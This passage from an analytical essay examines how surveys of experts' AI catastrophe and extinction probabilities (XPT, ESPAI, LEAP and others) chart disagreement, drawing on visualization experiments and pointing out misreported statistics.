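Bars can mislead in other ways, so the second experiment, with 434 people, showed each average as a single dot instead. Agreement with personal explanations was again about 7 points higher than with intervals covering most individual outcomes. It was 5 points higher than with a dot for each person, though that difference could be due to chance. In a third experiment, with 281 people, narrow confidence intervals raised agreement by 5 points compared with the wider intervals. In a fourth, with 266 people, whether the groups had equal numbers of dots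 made no difference.

If these results carry over, a reader who sees only the medians, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, may be too quick to conclude that one group is alarmist or the other complacent. Plotting each estimate as a dot would show that some superforecasters gave higher estimates than some AI experts. But opinions differ from wages, because a difference between two groups' opinions may well come from how their members think, so explaining it by what the members are like is not always a mistake.

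Showing individuals did not help in a study of political polls. In *Polarizing Political Polls*, Holder and Bearfield (2023) asked 1,212 Americans how strongly they supported five policies that few people know much about, such as importing prescription drugs from Canada. Before answering, some participants saw a chart with invented levels of support among Democrats and Republicans. Others saw one figure for all US adults, a sentence about which party favored the policy, or an unrelated picture.

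Participants moved toward their own party's position. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning participants was 19.8 points on a 100-point scale after they saw the party chart, 8.1 points wider than after the unrelated picture. The sentence widened the gap by 3.4 points. Participants also moved toward the figure for all adults when they were shown it, but this did not significantly change the gap.

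Holder and Bearfield hoped that showing how much the parties overlap would bring people closer together. In a further experiment with 750 people, they added hundreds of dots for individual voters. The gap was 12.9 points wider after people saw the dots split by party than after they saw the unrelated picture, but it did not change significantly when the dots showed US adults as a whole. The dots may not explain the increase from 8.1 to 12.9 points, because this experiment used only the two most partisan policies and had no party chart without dots for comparison.

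The two studies are easier to reconcile if the labels influence readers more than the dots do. Most labels in the wage experiments were neutral or described groups that readers had little reason to join, while the labels in the polls named the readers' own parties. Moving toward their party's position did not always make people more extreme. In an earlier experiment with 927 people, very conservative participants became more favorable to liberal gun policies after seeing their party's figures, which were probably less extreme than their own views.

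Most readers of an AI survey are neither superforecasters nor AI researchers, so they may feel less pull toward either group than partisans feel toward their party. Labels such as "AI company employees" and "AI critics" would be more likely to create that pull, because some readers will already have taken a side. Moving toward an expert's view also differs from moving toward a party's, because the expert may know something the reader doesn't.

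### Conflicting experts and vague experts

Experts can express the same overall uncertainty by disagreeing or by all giving a wide range. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* (Benjamin and Budescu, 2018) compared how people react to each. In the study, 130 students each saw three pairs of expert projections for sea-level rise over 50 years at ports in Southern California. In one pair, one expert projected 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both gave a range of 10 to 40 inches. In the third, one gave a range of 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40.

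Students' confidence in their own estimates was 4.3 on a seven-point scale when the experts agreed on a vague range and 3.8 when the experts conflicted. Students also rated the agreeing experts as more credible and more likely to be accurate. Similarly, Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people dislike conflict between sources more than vagueness. Benjamin and Budescu describe a study in which US insurers tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when two modeling firms disagreed, but more for house fires when both firms were vague.

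Most students seem to have compromised between the conflicting experts rather than sided with one. Their average best guess was 25.1 inches, almost exactly halfway between the experts' figures of 10 and 40 inches. An even split between those two figures would have produced a similar average, but with a standard deviation of about 15 inches, and the published standard error implies one of about 5 inches.

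Readers of a chart without an average may do the same and estimate one by eye. Their estimate would then probably be lower on a logarithmic axis than on a percent axis, as the invented panel's median is.

In a second study, Benjamin and Budescu tested 937 adults with 30 different pairs of ranges, along with the original conflicting and agreeing pairs. People again preferred vague agreement, although the difference in confidence was small (4.4 compared with 4.2). They rated ranges that partly overlapped or lay one inside the other much like full agreement, and ranges that only touched or had a gap between them much like conflict.

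This suggests that drawing each person's uncertainty can make a panel look less divided. Dario Amodei's range of 10% to 25% contains Geoffrey Hinton's more recent range of 10% to 20%. Their estimates overlap when drawn as bars, but look like different answers when drawn as dots at the midpoints, 17.5% and 15%. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% would look different from both in either format.

The adults in the second study also guessed lower than the students. Their average guess was about 3.7 inches below the midpoint when the experts conflicted and 2.2 inches below it when the experts agreed on a range. Benjamin and Budescu suggest that people may distrust the most threatening projections or suspect the experts behind them of being alarmist. Similar suspicions could make readers of an AI risk chart discount the high estimates. But these experiments had only two anonymous experts, who projected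 inches rather than probabilities, so we can't tell from them how readers would treat a large group of experts at 1% and a smaller one at 80%.

### Whether visible disagreement lowers trust

The lower credibility ratings for conflicting experts suggest that showing a division can make readers trust the experts less. Readers may also explain the disagreement differently. According to research that Benjamin and Budescu cite, people who know less about a topic or are less comfortable with numbers are more likely to blame incompetence. More knowledgeable people tend to suspect bias and conflicts of interest, while people who are better with numbers are more likely to attribute the disagreement to randomness in the events.

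A note explaining the disagreement may not be enough to restore trust. Benjamin and Budescu told participants that projections could differ because experts were unsure of important values, but the conflicting pair still got the worst ratings. They did not test a version without the note, so the note may have softened the reaction.

*Striking a Balance* found little evidence that showing more disagreement lowers trust. Participants rated charts for accuracy, fairness, reliability, trustworthiness and ease of understanding. In the first experiment, they gave mostly similar ratings to charts that showed every forecast as a line and charts that summarized the forecasts. Violin plots scored slightly higher than the charts with every line for fairness and ease of understanding, but that advantage disappeared in the second experiment. Charts that showed only the mean scored about half a point higher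 on a seven-point scale for ease of understanding than charts with every line, but not significantly higher on the other four measures.

The two lines of research may disagree because trust in a chart is different from trust in experts. A reader can believe that a chart accurately reports the forecasts and still think the forecasters don't know what will happen. When readers distrust a crowded chart, the cause may be its complexity rather than the disagreement it shows. *Vistrust* (2023) found that visual complexity can lower trust in charts about COVID-19 and crop disease. An experiment could separate the two causes by comparing a divided panel with a united one in charts with the same number of dots.

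Some loss of trust is also justified. Grace and colleagues point out about ESPAI that when experts give very different answers, only some of them can be close to the truth. In the invented panel, at most ten of the twenty experts are within five percentage points of the right probability, whatever it is. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate, so doubt about individual experts does not make their combined estimate worthless. A chart that kept readers' trust by hiding the disagreement would give them more confidence in the experts than the answers support.

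### Picking a side or inventing a consensus

One objection to showing a divided panel is that readers will choose the side they already like. Someone who wants to build AI quickly can cite the experts near 0%, and someone who wants to stop it can cite those near 90%. The poll experiments make this plausible when readers identify with the groups' labels. It seems less likely when the experts are anonymous, because political affiliation and belief in climate change made no detectable difference to people's responses in the sea-level experiments.

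People could still pick a side if a chart hid the division, because many experts have published their estimates. An article that quotes Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is very unlikely, gives readers two sides without showing how many experts are near each. A chart of every respondent's estimate shows how many there are, so a reader who sides with the group at 90% can see that it is a minority.

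There is stronger evidence for the opposite worry, that an average makes readers see a consensus that does not exist. People who saw only the mean of the COVID-19 forecasts assumed too narrow a range of outcomes, and people in the earlier boulder experiments underestimated variation when they saw only confidence intervals. A single figure can also pull readers toward it, as the one for all US adults did, so a chart showing only the invented panel's mean could pull them toward 27.3%.

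Readers who see every answer may still settle on a figure in the middle, as the students did with 10 and 40 inches, but they will at least have seen that the compromise is their own. To lower the risk that readers choose a side by its label, a designer can first draw all the respondents in one color, then compare professions or employers in a second chart.

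## How AI risk reports have displayed their results

AI risk surveys usually lead with a median or mean. How much readers can learn about the experts' disagreement depends on what else the report includes, such as percentiles, the number of answers in each range, or a public file of individual answers.

### A mean for each of 24 risks

From Scribner's bar chart alone, the 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities could be a mean or a median. The same figure appears as a mean in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic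 harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The 21.5% is the probability of catastrophic harm if governments and organizations take no further precautions.

The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for this mean, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If all 272 experts had rated the risk, the usual formula would give a standard deviation of about 40 points. That is close to the maximum of 41 points for a mean of 21.5%, which would require every expert to answer either 0% or 100%. Fewer experts therefore probably rated each risk. With 60 raters, the standard deviation would be about 19 points. To work out the spread from the interval, a reader needs the number of experts who rated that risk, not the size of the whole panel.

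Mean severity hides even more. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the mean probability of catastrophe is 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

Saeri and colleagues note that the experts put substantial probability on both catastrophic and middling harm, and take this as a sign of uncertainty about how large the harm will be. The panel's average can't establish that, because it could result from individual experts being unsure, from experts disagreeing with each other, or both.

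The definition of catastrophe could also create disagreement. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, and neglected others. An expert thinking of $100 billion in losses could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of a million deaths, even if both expected the same future.

The study's headline finding is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. All 24 risks would have met a 5% cutoff, even in the scenario with practical precautions.

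A chart of these means doesn't show whether the experts moved closer together over the three rounds. If half of a panel moved from 0% to 20% and the other half from 40% to 20%, the disagreement would vanish but the mean would stay at 20%. To show this, a chart must plot a separate distribution for each round or a line joining each expert's successive answers. Other researchers can draw such a chart because Saeri and colleagues have made all their data public.

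Even a clear narrowing of estimates would need interpretation. Saeri and colleagues hope that Delphi rounds remove artificial disagreement, such as that caused by misunderstood definitions, but they also recognize the risk of premature convergence. Experts who move toward the group's average after reading a good argument look the same on a chart as experts who move because they don't want to stand out. Their answers also stop being independent once they have seen one another's, so a narrower confidence interval in the last round would exaggerate how much the panel knows. Estimates may also not narrow much at all, since the XPT's participants did little to change one another's minds in four months.

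### Medians under two scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran in May and June 2026. Experts estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. They did this for a scenario with slow AI progress up to 2030 and for one with rapid progress.

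| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarizes these medians as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the second median is 12.5 times the first. The gap for 2030 is the widest on a logarithmic axis but the narrowest on a percent axis, as with the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT.

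The median can also rise fivefold when no expert's own estimate does. Suppose three experts answer 1%, 2% and 10% for slow progress. For rapid progress, the first expert answers 10% and the other two give the same answers as before. The median rises from 2% to 10%, but the only estimate that changed rose tenfold. A chart with a line joining each expert's two answers would show how each estimate changed.

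For another result, the institute linked each person's answers, dividing their probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The ranges in the post describe how unsure individual respondents were, rather than how much they disagreed. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. A box drawn on a chart from those three dates would show how unsure a typical expert is, and it would look the same if every expert had given those answers. Readers could easily mistake it for the range covering the middle half of the experts.

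One chart in LEAP's 2025 report showed the spread of experts' forecasts for various measures of progress by marking the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. For the share of new-drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the median forecast was 25%, but a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

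The survey in the 2025 LEAP report described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. The institute at first mistakenly reported these figures as the chances of the two scenarios.

Readers on an online forum raised two objections. The first is that a scenario can be the closest match without happening, since the panel has to choose one of three descriptions. The second is that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first expert gives rapid progress no chance of getting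 the most votes and the second gives it a 23% chance.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording. The corrected report says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary beneath the online announcement kept the original claim of a 23% chance.

The mistake affects the shape of the distribution as well as the headline. An expert who is certain that AI will progress rapidly, but expects colleagues to disagree over the descriptions, might predict that 60% of them will choose "rapid". A histogram of predicted votes could therefore have a hump in the middle even if most experts were nearly certain of one scenario or another. Predicted vote shares and probabilities both run from 0% to 100%, so readers can tell them apart only by the axis label. LEAP's later question about artificial general intelligence avoided the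 problem by asking for the probability that most of the panel would agree that it existed.

### The 2024 edition of ESPAI

AI Impacts has also announced results from a newer edition of ESPAI in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which describes the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". It calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.

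If the same fraction of respondents got each question in both years, the smaller sample alone would make confidence intervals for the 2024 averages about a third wider. On a timeline with the old bootstrap bands, a reader could mistake the wider bands for growing disagreement.

Adamczewski's recommended band, which covers the middle half of respondents, does not widen just because fewer people answer. AI Impacts can already draw it, because its *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced his new charts with open-source code. The questions have also stayed almost identical from year to year, so the 2023 and 2024 answers could share one chart. Shading in any chart of the 2024 results could show the spread of researchers' answers or only the precision of their average, so that is the first thing to check.

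### Who is on the chart

A survey for the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on existential risk, produced much higher estimates than ESPAI. It asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, without mentioning AI. The published results cover the 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

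The write-up describes the distribution of answers in more detail than most reports do. The most common range was 20% to 29%, and the authors saw a "secondary cluster" at 50% or higher, with nine people at 70% or above. It is less certain that this is a distinct cluster than the term suggests, because the range covers almost half the scale. The 75th percentile was 50%, so about 15 people must have answered 50% or more, and at least six or so of them were between 50% and 69%. Some may have chosen 50% as a round number. The answers could come from one group with a long tail, and only counts in narrower ranges would help to show whether they do.

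Respondents also had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. These two people could expect the same future and still appear far apart on the chart.

Critics of the survey objected to its description of the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. One guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking in the field, and noted that attendees could read memos arguing for certain priorities before they answered. An organizer replied that many had probably finished the survey before reading the memos. The write-up warns that people who work on existential risk have usually already concluded that it deserves attention.

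Before the event, the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was even more worried, with a median answer in the 40–60% range. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the difference from ESPAI's 5% to the self-selected audience. They also mention their slightly different wording, their use of ranges, and the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. A chart of the three medians at 5%, 25% and 50% would look like a disagreement about AI, though much of the difference comes from who was surveyed and what they were asked.

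Readers of the summit survey also disagreed about which kind of spread to compare. Attendees' dates for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence ranged from 2027 to 2045. One reader said that this understated the variation, since the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's range for the arrival of superintelligence was 2027 to 2195. Another pointed out that Kokotajlo's range described one person's beliefs, while the survey's described many people's midpoints. All 59 attendees could have had ranges as wide as his and still given midpoints within a few years of one another.

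Selection is a concern for ESPAI too, as only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, argues that the 5% median is not the result of worried researchers being more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out had all been the least worried, the true median would be the 47.5th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%.

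The median is hard to move partly because so many people answered exactly 5%, but other features of the distribution, and so of a chart that shows them, can still change. In the same worst case, the share of people who answered 10% or more to the first extinction question would drop slightly, from 47% to about 45%.

### Clusters of statements

The chart behind Field's two viewpoints is a network based on ratings from 1 to 5, not on probabilities. Each point is a statement that experts rated, and each line joins two statements whose ratings are correlated. A reader used to dot plots in which each point is a respondent could mistake the two clusters of statements for two clusters of experts.

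The lines can also represent weak relationships. Field drew a line between two statements wherever the correlation between their ratings was statistically significant and at least 0.25. At 0.25, ratings of one statement account for only about 6% of the variance in ratings of the other.

Field's table of averages includes a measure of spread. For the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the standard deviation was 1.32. It would be 1.41 if the answers were evenly divided among the five options, and 2 if half the experts chose 1 and half chose 5. The result therefore rules out an even split between 1 and 5, but the experts could still have formed two milder groups, since an even split between 2 and 4 has a standard deviation of only 1. A bar chart of how many experts chose each option would show whether they did.

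The averages also show that some of the comparisons depend on very few people. Safety researchers' mean rating of the off-switch statement was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics. All nine means for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimals, so this group probably had seven people. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's mean would have risen from 1.29 to 1.86. The pie chart of professions gives a total of 111 respondents, but its percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, or 86 in all.

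The table below compares the six surveys. The "Published data" column lists what is available beyond each survey's headline result, and the last column lists something readers can't learn from the survey's main display.

| Survey | Question | Respondents | Main display | Zeros | Headline | Published data | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 29 AI experts and other groups | Answers by group on a nonlinear axis | At the 0% end | Medians of 0.38% and 3% | Individual answers | How small the lowest answers are |
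| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | Means with standard errors on a percent axis | Part of the mean | Median of 5% | Individual answers, anonymized | Whether respondents form groups |
| LEAP, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Not given in the post | Medians for two scenarios | Part of the median | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Medians and summaries of reasoning | How each expert's answer changed |
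| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 59 | Answers in ten-point ranges | None; the lowest answer was 5% | Median of 25%, mean of 34% | Summary statistics and comments | Which outcome each person meant |
| Field, 2025 | Agreement with nine statements | 111 | Network of correlated statements | None; the scale starts at 1 | 78% want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks | Means and standard deviations | Any probability of catastrophe |
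| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | Catastrophic harm within five years, for 24 risks | 272 | Mean for each risk, in percent | Part of the mean | 18 risks at 10% or more | All data | How far apart the experts were |

### Numbers that change in the retelling

Few people who hear about these surveys see the charts. According to Scientific American, the headlines about ESPAI's 2023 results were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The AI Impacts summary had also reported that a third to a half of participants gave at least a 10% chance, and that the same people tended to have both high hopes and serious fears, but these findings are harder to fit into a headline.

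Researchers also simplify survey results. The LEAP experts gave a median probability of 60% that by 2040 AI would substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. The top quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the bottom quarter gave at most 30%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this as one quarter of experts giving 81% and another quarter giving only 30%. This wording makes it seem that everyone in each quarter gave the same estimate, and it leaves out the middle half of the panel.

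Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT gave a roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century, but that was the median for the AI experts alone. The superforecasters, who were about three times as numerous, had a median of 0.38%.

Field writes that the median expert in an earlier AI Impacts survey expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, while "10% answered 2026". These dates appear to come from the average timeline in the 2016 survey, where 10% and 50% are probabilities of reaching the milestone by a given year. If so, Field reported a 10% chance as the answer of 10% of the experts.

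People who write about surveys often work from the text, so a better chart would not have prevented all of these errors. A sentence they could copy might prevent more of them. "Half of the experts answered between 30% and 81%" is shorter than the version with two quarters, and it makes clear that the other half answered outside that range.

### Whether to chart hunches at all

Some critics object to the estimates themselves, however they are charted. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, responds to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. (Shendruk's article also gives the deadline as 2030, which is several years too early.) She calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign". The chance of rain tomorrow comes from physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than 100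 years of aviation data. Human extinction has no such record, so even an agreed method would have no data to work with.

Shendruk quotes a related argument from the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of existential risk have no knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If they are right, a chart that separates AI experts from the public shows that the groups disagree, but gives readers no reason to trust the experts' estimates more.

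Yet Shendruk illustrates her article with the estimates she rejects. She redrew the XPT's extinction forecasts on a pseudo-log axis, which gives more room to answers between 1% and 10%, and marked each group's median. The highest median was 4.75%, among general experts on existential risk. In nearly every group, the answers ran from 0% to about 75%, which doesn't surprise Shendruk, who considers the numbers made up.

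Her chart is the best argument for drawing such numbers at all, because it shows every answer. Readers can see that people who studied the same question for months still disagreed widely. The medians alone, some of them given to a hundredth of a percentage point, would make the XPT look like a set of careful measurements.

But the spread of a panel's estimates doesn't reliably show how much its members know. The full range depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, and it tends to grow as more people answer. More importantly, estimates can be close together without having a good basis. The language models in Kauk's study agreed with one another far more closely than the ESPAI researchers did, and some cited existing surveys and forecasts to explain their answers. If every expert had repeated a familiar figure of 5%, the chart would show a reassuring spike with no more evidence behind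 it than Shendruk's scattered dots. A chart of hunches should therefore be labelled as one, even when the hunches agree.

Shendruk also argues that averaging baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. That depends on the kind of error. Suppose each person's estimate is the true probability plus an error b that everyone shares and an individual error with a standard deviation of s. If the individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the expected squared error of the mean of n estimates is

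b² + s²/n

A larger survey shrinks the second term but not the first. With ESPAI's 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the second term corresponds to an error of only 0.6 points. If every researcher's estimate were ten points too high, however, the average would be too. Weather forecasters can find and correct a shared error by comparing their forecasts with what happened, but nobody can do that for extinction. Shendruk is therefore right that a bigger or newer survey would not solve the main problem, although averaging can remove some of the noise.

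Her evidence that experts guess no better than anyone else is weaker. She quotes Grace and colleagues' warning that AI researchers are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions in their survey. But experts can be inaccurate and still do better than laypeople, and the quoted passage does not compare the two.

Grace's FAQ defends the surveys on more modest grounds. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and the answers disprove this even if every probability in them is wrong. Policymakers also can't avoid guessing, since a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on some view of its dangers. Grace still advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and says further analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

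For the first of these arguments, a chart of the distribution is more useful than a median. A survey can measure whether AI researchers worry about extinction by counting how many gave it a substantial probability. Shendruk says that p(doom) is not a statistic. That is true of one person's estimate, but the share of researchers who answered 10% or more is a statistic about researchers.

Shendruk treats another imperfect dataset similarly. Her article charts monthly reports to the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm. She warns that the data are very imprecise, since people submit cases by hand and most are already public, but thinks they give a general picture. Forecasts of an unprecedented event are weaker evidence than reports of past ones, and readers of a survey chart would benefit from a similar warning beside the chart rather than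 in a methods appendix.

Such a warning could include one ESPAI result. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning they had at most discussed the subject a few times, had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the entire group. AI Impacts uses this to show that committed worriers did not inflate the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor might also expect the two medians to match. Coloring each respondent's dot by how much thought they had given the subject would let readers see whether the rest of the distribution also matches.
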